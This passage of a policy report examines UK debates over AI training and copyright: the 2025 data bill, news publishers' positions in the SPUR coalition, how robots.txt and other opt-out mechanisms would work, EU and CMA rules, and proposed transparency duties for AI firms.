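Ministers offered weaker measures when the bill reached the Commons. On 7 May 2025, the data minister, Chris Bryant, proposed two new clauses (Hansard, 2025). One required the government to assess the economic impact of all four options within 12 months of the bill becoming law, and the other required a report on the use of copyright works in AI development. MPs also debated stronger clauses, including one that would have made AI companies with links to the UK comply with British copyright law wherever they trained their models. None of the stronger clauses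 became law.

A bill normally has to pass both Houses in the same words, so this one went back and forth between them. Peers put a transparency duty in, MPs took it out, and peers voted for another version. PC Gamer counted five defeats for the government in the Lords. The government lost the fourth vote by 242 to 116 and the fifth, in early June, by 221 to 116. Before the last vote, Kidron said the government was "aiding and abetting what we have called in the house widespread theft" by standing in the way.

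The Commons formally rejected the first of these amendments on grounds of financial privilege, its claim to the final say over measures that cost public money, because the regulations would have needed someone to enforce them. The political reason was that ministers did not want to legislate on one part of the problem before deciding on the rest. In the consultation they had described transparency and the exception as a package, to be "progressed together". A transparency duty on its own would have given publishers much of what they wanted from the package and AI companies nothing, leaving ministers with less to offer publishers in return for an exception.

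That was a reasonable argument about bargaining but a weaker one about the merits, because ministers had not shown that a transparency duty would work badly without an exception. But peers were asking for a law whose cost nobody had properly assessed, and they left the hardest question, how much detail companies would have to publish, to regulations that ministers would write.

The Lords eventually gave way. The bill passed on 19 June 2025 with no transparency duty in it. A law firm's summary, Wiggin's *AI and copyright government publishes progress statement following consultation*, describes sections 135 and 136 of the Act as the position that the two Houses finally reached. Section 135 required the economic impact assessment. Section 136 required the report, which had to consider all four options and make proposals on each of these subjects:

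- technical measures and standards for controlling AI developers' access to copyright works
- the effect of copyright on developers' access to data
- what developers should disclose about the works they use
- licensing
- enforcement, including by a regulator

The report also had to deal with AI systems developed abroad. A further section, 137, required a progress statement in the meantime.

These duties all fell on the government, and AI companies did not have to disclose anything. But the peers had won a deadline. According to *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament* (Wilkins, 2026), the government had nine months from the day the Act passed, three fewer than Bryant had first proposed for the impact assessment. Ministers published on the last possible day, 18 March 2026.

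### Ministers change their tone

Ministers resumed talks in the summer of 2025. In July they invited the Guardian, the NMA, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, among others, to discuss how new working groups should operate. Gill Dennis, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, warned that "working groups have been tried before and failed".

The new groups had a narrower job than the one that tried to write a code in 2023. They were to advise ministers on technical standards, transparency, licensing and support for creative workers, and did not have to agree on anything. Attendance lists published by the UK government show that the Financial Times and the Guardian attended one session that autumn with Google, Microsoft and the AI company Anthropic. The BBC attended another on 2 December, about what a legal transparency duty might include. These three future founders of SPUR could therefore each speak directly to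 officials well before the coalition existed.

Ministers' language had also changed. In December 2024 they had called option 3 their proposed approach and said they needed "to act now". The progress statement of 15 December 2025 described it as the option that the consultation had "framed as the preferred one", and said the government was "continuing to consider all options". In a written statement to Parliament the same day, Liz Kendall (2025), by then the technology secretary, said the government's approach to copyright and AI had to drive growth across the economy, "including the creative industries".

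Ministers had still not committed to dropping option 3, and publishers had reason to worry about what would replace it. When SPUR launched, the government had not said what it would do.

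## What did the five founding publishers ask of lawmakers?

The five founders never made a joint request about the UK's proposed copyright exception. In SPUR's open letter of February 2026, they mentioned lawmakers only once, in general terms. Individually, some had been much more specific. The Financial Times told MPs in detail what it wanted, the BBC sent ministers a response to the consultation, and the Guardian and the Telegraph campaigned against the plan in print. Sky News backed existing copyright law in a joint letter with other news organisations.

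### One sentence about policymakers

The founders complained in the open letter that AI companies were using their journalism without common standards for permission or payment. They also worried that people would lose trust in the news if they could not tell how AI systems produced their answers. In the version that InPublishing reprinted, they set SPUR six aims:

- develop shared standards for the sustainable use of journalism
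- make licensing easier and bring publishers and AI developers closer together
- identify which tools for protecting intellectual property are missing, and support their creation
- offer high-value content through channels where the rights are already cleared
- assess the industry's existing infrastructure and where it needs new technology
- enable the transparent use of journalism at scale

None of these needs an Act of Parliament. Near the end of their statement, the founders said they would work with technology companies, and with policymakers on "a modern regulatory framework that protects publisher rights" and makes clear what society expects of AI developers. They did not mention a text and data mining exception, an opt-out, a bill or the UK government, although ministers had to publish their report on copyright and AI within three weeks.

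The sentence shows that the founders wanted some regulation as well as voluntary standards. But a "modern regulatory framework" could mean a transparency duty, tougher competition rules for search engines or a new copyright statute, so the phrase was too vague to turn into legislation. The founders evidently cared about the exception, since by then all five had either attacked the government's plan or defended existing copyright law, but SPUR itself had not said that it opposed the opt-out.

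The founders were probably vague because they were recruiting publishers from around the world. A Belgian newspaper group that already operates under the EU's opt-out had little reason to join a campaign about British legislation.

In June 2026 the SPUR Coalition's website listed the same six aims as its programme of work but omitted the sentence about policymakers. It described the coalition's purpose as shaping the "technical and commercial environment" in which owners control and monitor AI's use of their work. SPUR does not appear to have published a submission to the government, Parliament or a regulator since its launch. In October, Granger reported, it called on AI companies to "come to the table" because it wanted their retrieval and citation of news to be tracked.

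### The founders' separate positions

The table compares what each founder has said, alone or in a joint letter or campaign, with the demands of the News Media Association (NMA), the newspapers' trade body. A publisher marked with a dash may still have a view.

| | Exception | Opt-out | Transparency | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times | Opposed it; wanted to keep existing law | Objected that owners could only assert their rights after the copying | Wanted AI firms to disclose training data and retrieval | Direct or collective |
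| BBC | Opposed any change that weakened protection | Called the government's proposals "currently unworkable" | — | Fair licences and authorised use |
| Guardian | Campaigned against it | — | Wants bots to identify themselves | Opposed use without payment |
| Sky News | Backed the existing copyright regime | — | — | — |
| Telegraph | Campaigned against it | Criticised it, but misdescribed how it would work | Wants bots to identify themselves | Opposed use without payment |
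| NMA | Opposes any new exception, including for commercial research | Calls it "unworkable" | Wants transparency requirements within existing copyright law | Licensing as the default |

None of the five seems to have asked ministers to set prices or force AI companies to buy licences. That fits what the wider creative industries told the UK government. They mostly wanted transparency rules, and expected licensing to grow once copyright owners could see who was using their work.

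### The Financial Times

Matt Rogerson, the newspaper's director of global public policy, gave evidence to two Commons committees on 4 February 2025, three weeks before the consultation closed. According to UK Parliament's transcript, he said the consultation left out the option he wanted, which was to keep copyright law as it was and add transparency measures. He also said he thought well of the measures that publishers had worked on with officials under the previous government.

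"There is nothing wrong with UK copyright law," Rogerson told the MPs, adding that AI companies had clearly been breaching it. His claim about the breach was weaker, because UK law does not generally apply to copying abroad. Keeping the law as it was would have left much of the training he objected to outside its scope.

But Rogerson also urged MPs to vote for Baroness Kidron's amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which went further. Maher reported that the version peers had passed the week before would have explicitly made AI companies subject to UK copyright law. At the same hearing, Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition, a lobby group for technology start-ups, objected that this version would apply to models developed abroad, which companies would then be unable to offer in Britain. Rogerson seemed to regard the threat of exclusion from a market as an advantage. He praised the EU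 for barring products whose makers had not complied with its law, and called this the "biggest disincentive to piracy that there is".

He thought the consultation focused too much on training. News publishers were more worried about AI products that gave readers the substance of an article and so replaced a visit to the newspaper's website. His main example was Perplexity, an AI search engine that charges its users. He also said that Google and Microsoft were selling AI developers access to their search indexes, the copies of web pages they keep to rank results. A newspaper has to let them copy its pages to appear in search results. Rogerson said that publishers had asked who was buying this access and got no answer.

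If he was right, blocking an AI company's own crawler would not be enough, because the company could get the Financial Times's water investigation from a search index instead. He therefore wanted transparency about retrieval as well as training. He described knowing what data had gone into a model as "fairly basic stuff", and did not ask for the numbers inside it. To show the scale of scraping, he cited an AI company that works with publishers. It had counted about 1,000 different bots scraping some 3,000 publishers, with an average of 15 targeting each publisher.

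Rogerson wanted AI companies to be able to license work from publishers individually or collectively, and he thought collective licences would be especially useful to small publishers. He rejected the argument that finding all the owners was too difficult. He said the Newspaper Licensing Agency already sold licences to media monitoring services on behalf of the press, and that AI companies had not used such routes "because they do not want to pay". That may be true of some large companies, but a start-up could be willing to pay and still be unable to afford a licence.

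Ali's organisation favoured option 2, the broad exception with no opt-out. Rogerson was surprised that start-ups wanted this, because the largest foreign companies would get the same access, leaving British firms with no advantage over them. An exception could still make training cheaper for a London start-up, even if it didn't improve the start-up's position against Google. Rogerson would have preferred a joint project between smaller AI companies and British publishers.

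Two of his other requests received less attention. He wanted the government to examine whether people were abusing the exception for non-commercial research, and cited videos from academic research that were later used to train Meta's Llama models. He also asked for a more detailed assessment of the economic effects of the government's proposals, and Parliament required one four months later.

Rogerson had been the Guardian's policy director, but he gave this evidence for the Financial Times. The newspaper already had a licensing deal with OpenAI, so it was defending both a principle and a market in which it was selling.

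### The BBC and Sky News

The BBC's objections were much shorter, at least in the summary of its consultation response quoted in *‘Unsustainable status quo’* (Maher, 2025). Rhodri Talfan Davies, the executive responsible for generative AI at the BBC, called the government's proposals "currently unworkable" and said they would not achieve ministers' own aims.

Davies also said that the government could meet its aims without weakening the protection of content. Almost any new exception would weaken it, so the BBC might have opposed even an opt-out that worked, although the word "currently" might suggest otherwise. He preferred a system of fair licences and authorised use. He was otherwise positive about AI, which the BBC was already using to subtitle programmes and translate news. The published extracts don't cover a transparency duty. The BBC attended the government's meeting about one in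 December 2025, but that doesn't show which side it took.

Sky News does not appear to have published its own consultation response. Its clearest intervention was a joint letter to Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, for the launch of an NMA campaign. David Rhodes of Sky News signed it with Deborah Turness of BBC News and the heads of ITN and the NMA. According to InPublishing's *2025 Journalism Matters campaign launches* (2025), they wanted ministers to give the UK's copyright regime "full and unconditional support" and to back the Competition and Markets Authority, the competition regulator, against anticompetitive behaviour by technology platforms.

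The request about competition relates to Rogerson's complaint about search indexes. If a publisher had the legal right to refuse Google's crawler but would lose most of its search traffic by doing so, stronger copyright law would not remove that pressure, but a competition regulator might be able to separate the use of content for search from its use for AI. City AM's *Starmer urged to back journalism as AI erodes trust in UK media* described the letter as a call for new powers for regulators, but according to InPublishing, the signatories wanted ministers to support the regulator in using powers that Parliament had already given it.

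Rhodes added that Sky News supported "clear, fair rules of the road", a phrase that could describe almost any policy in this debate. Dana Strong, chief executive of its parent company, Sky Group, was blunter. She said some consequences of the opt-out were "impossible to police" and wondered how small producers would keep up when a company of Sky's size already spent so much on protecting its rights. Piracy Monitor's *Should the UK open copyrighted works to unlicensed data mining* reports that she was speaking at the Enders and Deloitte conference in June, where Jon Slade proposed his "NATO for news". A BBC executive also criticised the exception there. Sky News may well have shared Strong's view, but she was speaking for a group that also sells films, sport and broadband.

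### The Guardian and the Telegraph

The Guardian made its most distinctive argument in evidence to an earlier House of Lords inquiry. Guardian Media Group complained of a "one sided bargain" that could make people less willing to invest in an open web, where anyone can read pages freely. Press Gazette quoted it as saying that this arguably mattered more to the Guardian than to any other news publisher, because its mission was to make its journalism as widely available as possible.

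The Financial Times can keep most of its articles behind a paywall, which gives it some protection even when the law is unclear. If the Guardian did the same, it would give up part of its purpose. In its evidence, the Guardian warned about incentives but did not specify which law it wanted. It does not appear to have published its response to the 2024 consultation, so its opposition to the exception is clearest from the "Make It Fair" campaign.

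The Telegraph took part in the same campaign, and its editorial line warned against both over-regulation and a free-for-all. It sounded warier of new law than the Financial Times, though the Telegraph's editor later signed a request for new legislation. A publisher could carry the campaign's front page and prefer either option 0, which left the law alone, or option 1, which strengthened it.

### The News Media Association

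The News Media Association (NMA) has been the most persistent voice in Westminster and the least willing to compromise on copyright exceptions. Its *AI & Copyright* calls on the government to support existing copyright law unambiguously, make clear that licensing is the default, and introduce transparency requirements so that creators can see how, where and when AI companies use their work.

It does not speak for all of SPUR's founders. City AM describes it as representing national and regional publishers and names it separately from the BBC and Sky, so it does not seem to represent the two broadcasters. The Financial Times, the Guardian and the Telegraph are the kind of national newspapers it represents, but they have also lobbied for themselves and need not share all its views.

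Like the Financial Times, the News Media Association (NMA) supported the Kidron amendments. It asked the Commons committee examining the data bill to vote down the government's attempts to remove the clauses that peers had added, arguing that the clauses would make existing copyright law enforceable. The NMA has therefore been asking for a new statute while telling ministers not to change copyright law. Those requests are compatible if the statute only makes companies disclose what they do, but harder to reconcile if it also extends British law to training abroad.

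Owen Meredith, the NMA's chief executive, gave evidence on 4 November 2025 at the first session of another Lords inquiry, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. He was news publishers' main representative in the inquiry. The witness list in the committee's report, *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026), includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI but does not appear to include any of SPUR's five founders. SPUR itself could not have given evidence because the committee finished its report two days before the coalition launched.

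The committee recommended that ministers rule out an exception with an opt-out and legally require transparency about training data. Meredith welcomed the report on 6 March and asked for one "swift, simple step", a public promise not to change copyright law. He argued in the News Media Association's *NMA Welcomes Lords Select Committee Report On AI And Copyright* (2026) that AI companies had exploited the government's indecision, which had "chilled the licensing market".

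That is plausible, since a company has less reason to pay for articles if Parliament may soon let it copy them for free. The NMA also says that a licensing market already exists and can grow, citing a review that it and two other publishing bodies commissioned from the consultancy Oliver & Ohlbaum. Both claims could be true, but neither shows how many more deals publishers would have made if ministers had ruled out the exception sooner.

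The NMA says that 95% of respondents to the consultation agreed that AI companies must license copyright works, but it probably reached that figure by adding the 88% of online respondents who chose option 1 to the 7% who wanted no change. Only option 1 would have required a licence in all cases; leaving the law unchanged would have kept its existing exceptions.

When ministers dropped their preference for the opt-out plan on 18 March, Meredith immediately warned that replacing it with an exception for "science and research" or "commercial research" could be even more harmful (News Media Association, 2026). He did not explain why, but such an exception might have no opt-out, and almost any AI company can describe training a model as research. Rogerson had made a similar point to MPs a year earlier, when he asked why AI needed the Financial Times's full archive to cure cancer.

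### The October 2026 letter to Andy Burnham

By October 2026 the newspapers were asking for something narrower, a law to make bots identify themselves. News and technology executives wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, urging him to support Damian Hinds's bill, which would do this. The bill followed a similar attempt in New York state (Tobitt, 2026, *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping*).

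The executives contrasted the "distant, existential risks" that dominate discussion of AI with the harm from unidentifiable bots, which they said were already taking valuable content, costing businesses money and weakening the market for reliable information. They linked this harm to democracy, saying that people need trustworthy journalism, and told Burnham that all that was missing was "a decision to act". The passages Tobitt quotes contain no figures for these harms.

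Eight people signed for the national newspapers:

- Anna Bateson, chief executive of Guardian Media Group
- Chris Evans, editor of The Daily Telegraph
- Chris Longcroft, publisher of The Times and The Sunday Times
- Danny Groom, chief executive of the Daily Mail
- Dominic Carter, publisher of The Sun
- Geoff Maynard, editor-in-chief of the Daily and Sunday Express
- Jon Slade, chief executive of the Financial Times
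- Neil McIntosh, editor of the Daily Record

Bateson and Slade had also signed SPUR's open letter. Evans signed this letter for the Telegraph, whose chief executive, Anna Jones, had signed SPUR's. The other five signatories came from The Times, The Sun and other newspapers outside SPUR's founding group, so the bill had support beyond the coalition's founders.

The request was more modest than those of early 2025. Hinds's bill would not decide whether AI companies need permission to train on journalism, so a newspaper could support it whatever it thought of the exception. That probably helped rival titles to agree. The request also gave Burnham an easier choice than ministers had faced over the exception, because he could help publishers by backing Hinds's bill or introducing a similar one, without settling the copyright question.

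Others signed besides the eight, but it is unclear whether the BBC or Sky News did. The two broadcasters and SPUR do not appear to have taken separate public positions on the bill.

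## Would an opt-out work for a news publisher?

The BBC and the News Media Association (NMA) both considered the government's plan unworkable, and they were partly right. A newspaper could probably keep AI companies that respect an opt-out off its own website. It would have much more trouble with copies of its articles on other sites, articles companies had already collected, and crawlers that hide who runs them. Google was a further problem because it also uses the pages it collects for search in its AI summaries.

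### How the opt-out would have operated

The government's option 3 would have let an AI company copy an article if the company had lawful access to it and the owner had not reserved its rights. Lawful access would have covered anything free to read online, as well as paywalled articles if the company had a subscription. Respondents to the consultation disagreed about its limits. Many copyright owners argued that permission to stream music should not include permission to mine it, while some researchers feared that a strict reading would hinder their work.

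Owners of online works would have had to reserve their rights in a form that software could detect. An "all rights reserved" notice at the foot of a page might not have been enough, though some respondents wanted ministers to explore whether software could read one. The UK government said that blocking a crawler through robots.txt would count as a valid opt-out. The exception would also have covered retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), so a publisher could have used the same file to keep its articles out of chatbot answers.

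News publishers already use robots.txt, so option 3 would have changed the file's legal effect more than its contents. If a publisher had forgotten to block a crawler, the crawler could usually have copied the publisher's work legally.

### A robots.txt file, line by line

Suppose the Financial Times wants search engines to list all its pages and wants no part in training. It is happy for a chatbot to retrieve its daily news, but not its investigations. If there were only three crawlers in the world, called SearchBot, TrainingBot and AnswerBot, it could publish this file:

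```
User-agent: SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: TrainingBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: AnswerBot
Disallow: /investigations/
```

Each "User-agent" line names the crawler that the next line applies to. The slash in "Allow: /" stands for the whole site, so SearchBot may visit every page. "Disallow: /" bars TrainingBot from the whole site. The last line bars AnswerBot from any page whose address begins with "/investigations/", including the one about the water company, but lets it fetch everything else.

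A compliant crawler requests this file before any other page, finds the rules listed under its name, and skips the addresses they disallow. The file cannot block a crawler that ignores it.

The rules also govern only a crawler's visits, not what its operator later does with the copies. If SearchBot's operator decided to train a model on the pages it had collected for search, the newspaper could object only by blocking SearchBot and disappearing from its results. A newer standard, Really Simple Licensing, lets publishers add licence terms to the file, including which uses they permit.

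### Following the water investigation

Even if TrainingBot obeys the file and doesn't open the water investigation, its operator may get the text from somewhere else. The Financial Times might sell the article to a foreign newspaper with its own website and robots.txt file. If that newspaper allows TrainingBot, the crawler can copy the investigation there. The Financial Times could make blocking the same crawlers a condition of the sale, but it would then have to keep checking the buyers' robots.txt files.

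Readers make copies too. Someone posts a screenshot of the first four paragraphs on social media, and a blogger quotes the most damaging email. The newspaper controls neither site, and software can easily turn the screenshot back into text.

Whether option 3 would have allowed an AI company to use these copies depends on whether an opt-out covers every copy of a work or only copies in particular places. The Alliance for IP, which represents copyright owners, wanted a reservation to apply "irrespective of when, where and how [a work] might be copied". Many AI developers wanted it to apply only at the place where a crawler finds the work. That would be far easier to follow, because a crawler can check one file but cannot determine whether the owner of the text in a screenshot has opted out elsewhere. However, the newspaper's own opt-out would then not cover copies of its journalism in other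 places.

Timing causes a similar dispute. If the Financial Times blocks TrainingBot in June, the block doesn't remove a copy the crawler made in May. Alina Trapova asked in a consultation response for University College London whether an opt-out could take effect after the mining had happened. OpenAI feared that it would have to check its data for new reservations before every training run, in "a cycle of verification, removal, and retraining". That would be a real burden, but a newspaper has decades of articles online, and an opt-out that covers only future visits would come too late for much of its archive.

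New crawlers are easier to deal with. A fourth crawler that the file above does not name could visit the whole site. The newspaper could disallow all unnamed crawlers by adding the lines "User-agent: \*" and "Disallow: /". This would also exclude new search engines and web archives until someone added them to the file. Several website platforms now let users block common AI crawlers by ticking a box, which would help the weekly paper with four staff.

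Blocking crawlers by name does not stop those that give a false name. The NMA told the consultation that some AI developers were impersonating reputable bots, imitating human readers and switching between internet addresses to avoid detection. Under option 3, a company that copied a reserved article in this way would have fallen outside the exception, so the publisher would have had a claim against it. But the publisher would first have had to identify the company, which is why publishers also want laws against undisclosed crawlers.

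Publishers can back up their robots.txt file by blocking AI crawlers. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites, began a service that blocks these crawlers by default and lets site owners admit the ones they want. A crawler cannot simply ignore this block as it can robots.txt, but Cloudflare can only block crawlers it recognises.

### Metadata and registries

A publisher can also attach a reservation to a file, or enter the work in a central register.

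| | Copies on other sites | Material already collected | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site-level signal, such as robots.txt | Not covered | Not covered | Crawlers can ignore it |
| File-level metadata | Covered while the metadata survives | Covered if the owner tagged the file before collection | Platforms often remove it |
| Central registry | Covered if software recognises the work | Could be covered | Someone has to run it, and AI companies have to check it |

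Metadata is most useful for photographs. Adobe told the consultation that its preferred standard could attach a "do not train" tag that stays with a picture wherever it appears. But the photographers' association said metadata "is not robust, cannot be locked, and is editable at a later date", and that platforms frequently strip it out when people upload a picture. Metadata is even less reliable for text, because anyone who copies and pastes from an article leaves its metadata behind.

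The advantage of a registry is that an AI company could check a collection it already holds against it, wherever each item came from. The European Commission has commissioned a feasibility study of such a registry. A newspaper may publish hundreds of articles a day, so it would need to register them automatically. AI companies would need software that could identify an article after someone had shortened or reformatted it. The music industry already uses such software to find recordings, and an opt-out that covered screenshots and syndicated copies would probably need similar software for text.

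### The IETF and the problem of RAG

A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a more precise opt-out. Publishers would state preferences about types of use instead of naming individual crawlers. The Financial Times could refuse training by anyone, including companies founded later. It could also allow a search company to index a page but not train on it.

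The group planned to finish two documents by August 2026, according to IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*. One defines the types of use, and the other explains how to attach preferences to web pages. The draft of the second had expired by July. Keller and Thomson issued a new draft of the first, *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026), in August and warned that its contents did not reflect a consensus.

Much of the disagreement concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An earlier draft separated training from the use of content as input to a trained model, which included RAG. As Open Future (2026) explains, this assumed that the two phases were easy to tell apart. Search makes the distinction harder because a conventional search engine and a chatbot may fetch the same page for the same question, and Google shows links and AI summaries together. If "search" includes the summaries, a publisher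 that permits search also permits them. If it does not, search companies may have to separate features they have combined.

The group took the disputed terms about search and AI output out of its drafts so it could work on the rest. Several participants were unhappy with this, and one called RAG "the central issue", according to minutes published by the IETF. RAG was back on the agenda in April 2026 (IETF, *Minutes interim-2026-aipref-01*, 2026), and in May Le Meur (2026) posted another proposal to restart the discussion. A standard limited to training would not cover RAG, which Matt Rogerson of the Financial Times told MPs worried news publishers more.

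In April, members also raised the issue of private deals. The Financial Times has a licence with OpenAI, so it might want to refuse training in general but allow it for OpenAI. In any case, the IETF group is not building a means of enforcement, so compliance would be voluntary, as it is with robots.txt.

### Two predictions about the same plan

In its March 2026 report, the government described two ways that option 3 could have turned out. In one, so many owners would opt out that AI developers could not gather enough material under the exception. Developers would still need licences, especially for the most valuable work, so the exception would change little. Large companies might be able to fill the gaps from other sources, but start-ups probably could not.

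In the other scenario, many owners never opt out because it is too difficult or their work appears on too many platforms. AI developers can then train on most of what is online without paying, much as they could under option 2, the broad exception with no opt-out. Publishers said anyone trying to sell a licence would be "competing with free".

Publishers and several AI developers both opposed the plan, the publishers because they expected the opt-out to fail and the developers because they expected it to work. Publishers wanted a reservation that followed an article wherever it appeared, while the developers wanted one that applied only on the publisher's own site. If ministers had made the opt-out more effective for publishers, they would have made the exception less useful to developers.

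Both predictions could also have come true for different publishers. The Financial Times would have opted out on the first day, but a local paper might not have. In that case, an AI company would have got the local paper's parish council reports for free, but not the Financial Times's water investigation. Some evidence suggests that many publishers who run their own websites would have opted out. According to Cloudflare figures cited by the UK government, websites completely blocked AI crawlers more often than any other kind in 2025. The government still considered the number of opt-outs too uncertain to forecast the plan's effects, and gave this as one reason it no longer preferred the plan.

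### What has happened in the EU

The EU adopted a similar exception in 2019, in Article 4 of its directive on copyright in the digital single market. It has the same two conditions as option 3, lawful access and no machine-readable reservation of rights, but the directive does not specify which signals count as a reservation.

A photographer, Robert Kneschke, tested the exception by suing LAION, a German organisation that compiles datasets of links to images with descriptions. The Hamburg courts found that Article 4 could cover copies made while analysing works and assembling a training dataset, as long as the works were lawfully accessible and not reserved. An owner therefore has to opt out before the dataset builder copies the work, which may be long before any AI company trains on it and before the owner has even heard of that company.

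The EU has since put more pressure on AI companies to obey the signals. Those that sign the code of practice under its AI Act commit to following robots.txt and to identifying and respecting rights reservations in metadata. British publishers may benefit, because companies are likely to use the same crawlers and settings in several countries.

The EU's highest court has not yet ruled on how these rules apply to chatbots. Its first case about generative AI is Like Company v Google, in which a Hungarian publisher complains about Google's Gemini chatbot. One of the court's advocates general advised it on the case on 3 November 2026, in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026). The court was still deliberating in late November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*.

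Like Company publishes a free news site about Lake Balaton. It reported that a singer hoped to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. Someone asked Gemini to summarise the article, and its answer described a pool 25 metres long and objections from critics, neither of which was in the article. The company sued under an EU right for press publishers, which the UK does not have.

Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. He gave a provisional view anyway. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that he thought Article 4 generally permitted training unless the publisher had opted out.

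He was stricter about retrieval. In his view, a chatbot's use of an article can infringe the publisher's right if it gets around a paywall or a block on bots. It can also infringe if the answer imitates how the journalist told the story so closely that readers have no reason to open the article. By this test, a faithful summary is riskier for Google than an inaccurate one. The dolphin summary probably met neither condition.

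Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that publishers of free articles had implicitly agreed to this use. If the judges follow him, a publisher that blocks AI crawlers will have a stronger case than one that leaves its pages open, although the second will keep its rights. Under the opinion, chatbots could still repeat the facts in the articles.

Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that Szpunar assumes publishers can bargain with Google. Schrepel says no competition authority has found that they can. If a publisher cannot afford to refuse, the right to do so is worth little to it.

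### Refusing Google

A newspaper has to allow Google's search crawler to appear properly in search results, but Google also used the pages the crawler collected to write AI Overviews, the summaries above the links. Google-Extended, a control Google offered for its AI products outside search, did not keep articles out of AI Overviews, and publishers were unsure how it worked. Fortune (2026) reported that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had found that news publishers lost traffic after AI Overviews arrived because fewer people clicked through to articles.

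The CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in search in October 2025, which allowed it to impose rules on the company. It set out the final terms on 3 June 2026 in CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). For content that Google collects for search, the company has to:

- let publishers withhold it from training, including fine-tuning, and from grounding, both in AI search features and in other products such as Gemini
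- let them withhold single pages or whole sections of a site from AI answers in search
- avoid ranking or displaying publishers differently in ordinary search results because they opted out
- avoid getting the withheld content by another route, such as paying someone else to crawl the site
- explain how it uses the content, and give publishers figures on how people engage with it in AI search features
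- take reasonable steps to credit publishers clearly and accurately, with a way for users to reach the original

The requirement covers AI answers shown to users in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. Most of it was due to take effect in early December 2026, six months after the CMA issued its notice, with the controls for single pages following in March 2027. Google was already introducing parts of the new controls in August, according to the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026).

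Google argued that page-level controls would force it to crawl sites constantly, but the CMA replied that it had seen no evidence of this. Page-level controls matter to a newspaper because they let it keep the water investigation out of AI Overviews while leaving in a story it wants as many people as possible to find.

The BBC, the Financial Times and the Guardian's owner each wanted separate controls for training, fine-tuning and grounding, partly so that publishers could bargain over each use. The CMA declined to separate the controls further because it thought this would make them too complicated. Google also does not have to offer different settings for AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational search feature, or remove articles that it has already added to its models. It may still use open-source datasets, which the Financial Times and the Guardian's owner opposed because these may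 contain copies of articles that a publisher has withheld.

The CMA's rules resemble option 3, the opt-out that ministers gave up. Under that option, a publisher that did nothing would have lost its copyright claim over the mining. But the CMA treats its requirement as independent of copyright policy, so a publisher that leaves Google's controls alone should keep whatever claim it had. The rules bind only Google, so publishers still have to rely on robots.txt and copyright law against other AI companies.

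Even with a ban on ranking penalties, a newspaper that opts out may lose readers. Some respondents told the CMA that AI Overviews are now so prominent that publishers may feel unable to leave them. Suppose the Financial Times withholds its water investigation from AI Overviews and three rivals report the same facts that afternoon. Google can write its summary from their articles and link to them instead, so the Financial Times loses the link even though it did the original reporting.

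A publisher would be less exposed if its competitors opted out too, but the CMA has left that decision to each publisher. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, and the consumer group Which? wanted the CMA to move faster on fair terms, including payment. The CMA said it would monitor whether publishers could secure fair payment under the new rules and would bring forward further measures "if needed".

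## What would AI firms have to disclose under a transparency duty?

Parliament could make AI firms disclose what they trained a model on, who runs their crawlers and why, or which sources they used to write an answer. UK law doesn't generally require any of these disclosures. The Kidron amendments to the 2025 data bill would have covered both training and retrieval, while Damian Hinds's June 2026 bill covers only crawlers.

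Reportedly, over 90% of those who answered the consultation's question on transparency wanted AI developers to disclose the sources of their training material. According to the UK government, the creative industries wanted mandatory standards, while technology companies supported transparency but thought commitments should be "high-level and industry-led". Respondents who supported disclosure could therefore still disagree about most of what a law should contain.

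### What a publisher could do with the information

If the Financial Times learned that a company had trained a model on its water investigation, it could sue or ask for payment. Its chances in court would depend heavily on where the copying happened, as Getty found when it had to drop its training claim. If AI firms had to disclose where they copied material as well as what they copied, publishers would at least know which country's law to rely on.

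Publishers get information about crawlers earlier, while they can still prevent the copying or charge for it. Tobitt reported in June 2026 that some publishers had begun adding "search-only contracts" to their websites' terms, hoping to invoice for each scraped article without having to bring a long copyright case. To send an invoice, they need to know who operates the crawler.

A publisher that knows who operates a crawler may still not know which AI company bought the copies of its content. Digiday's *WTF is a stealth crawler?* explains that some crawlers reach sites through third-party scraping services, so the publisher might learn only the scraping service's name.

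Disclosure about answers would show how often a chatbot used the water investigation after fetching it. The Financial Times could then charge for each use or check whether the chatbot was getting the story wrong. Links in an answer show only some of this, because a chatbot may read ten pages and link to three. SPUR's Content Telemetry Standard is an attempt to track such uses. A list of training documents would be no substitute, because it wouldn't show which documents had influenced a particular answer.

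### From a public summary to a list of files

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template the European Commission issued in July 2025. A company names the main public datasets it used, says whether it licensed material, and describes any data it took from users or generated with other AI models. It also lists the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content it scraped from them. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

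A large company that had scraped two million domains would list 200,000 of them. The Financial Times would very probably be on the list, but the weekly paper with four staff might well not be. A small company that had scraped the same two million would list only 1,000. Neither list would show which articles the company had copied. If the company had downloaded its text from Common Crawl instead of scraping it, it would name that collection, and the newspaper would have to search Common Crawl's index to find its own pages. The template also leaves out articles that a chatbot fetches to answer a question, unless the company trains the model on them.

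California's rules, in force since 1 January 2026, require less detail about websites. Developers of generative AI must post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of items, and when they collected the material. They must also say whether the datasets include copyright works and whether they bought or licensed any of them. A "yes" to the copyright question is almost useless to the owner of one article, because almost any large collection of web pages contains copyright works. The licensing answer is more useful, since a publisher can compare it with the deals it knows about.

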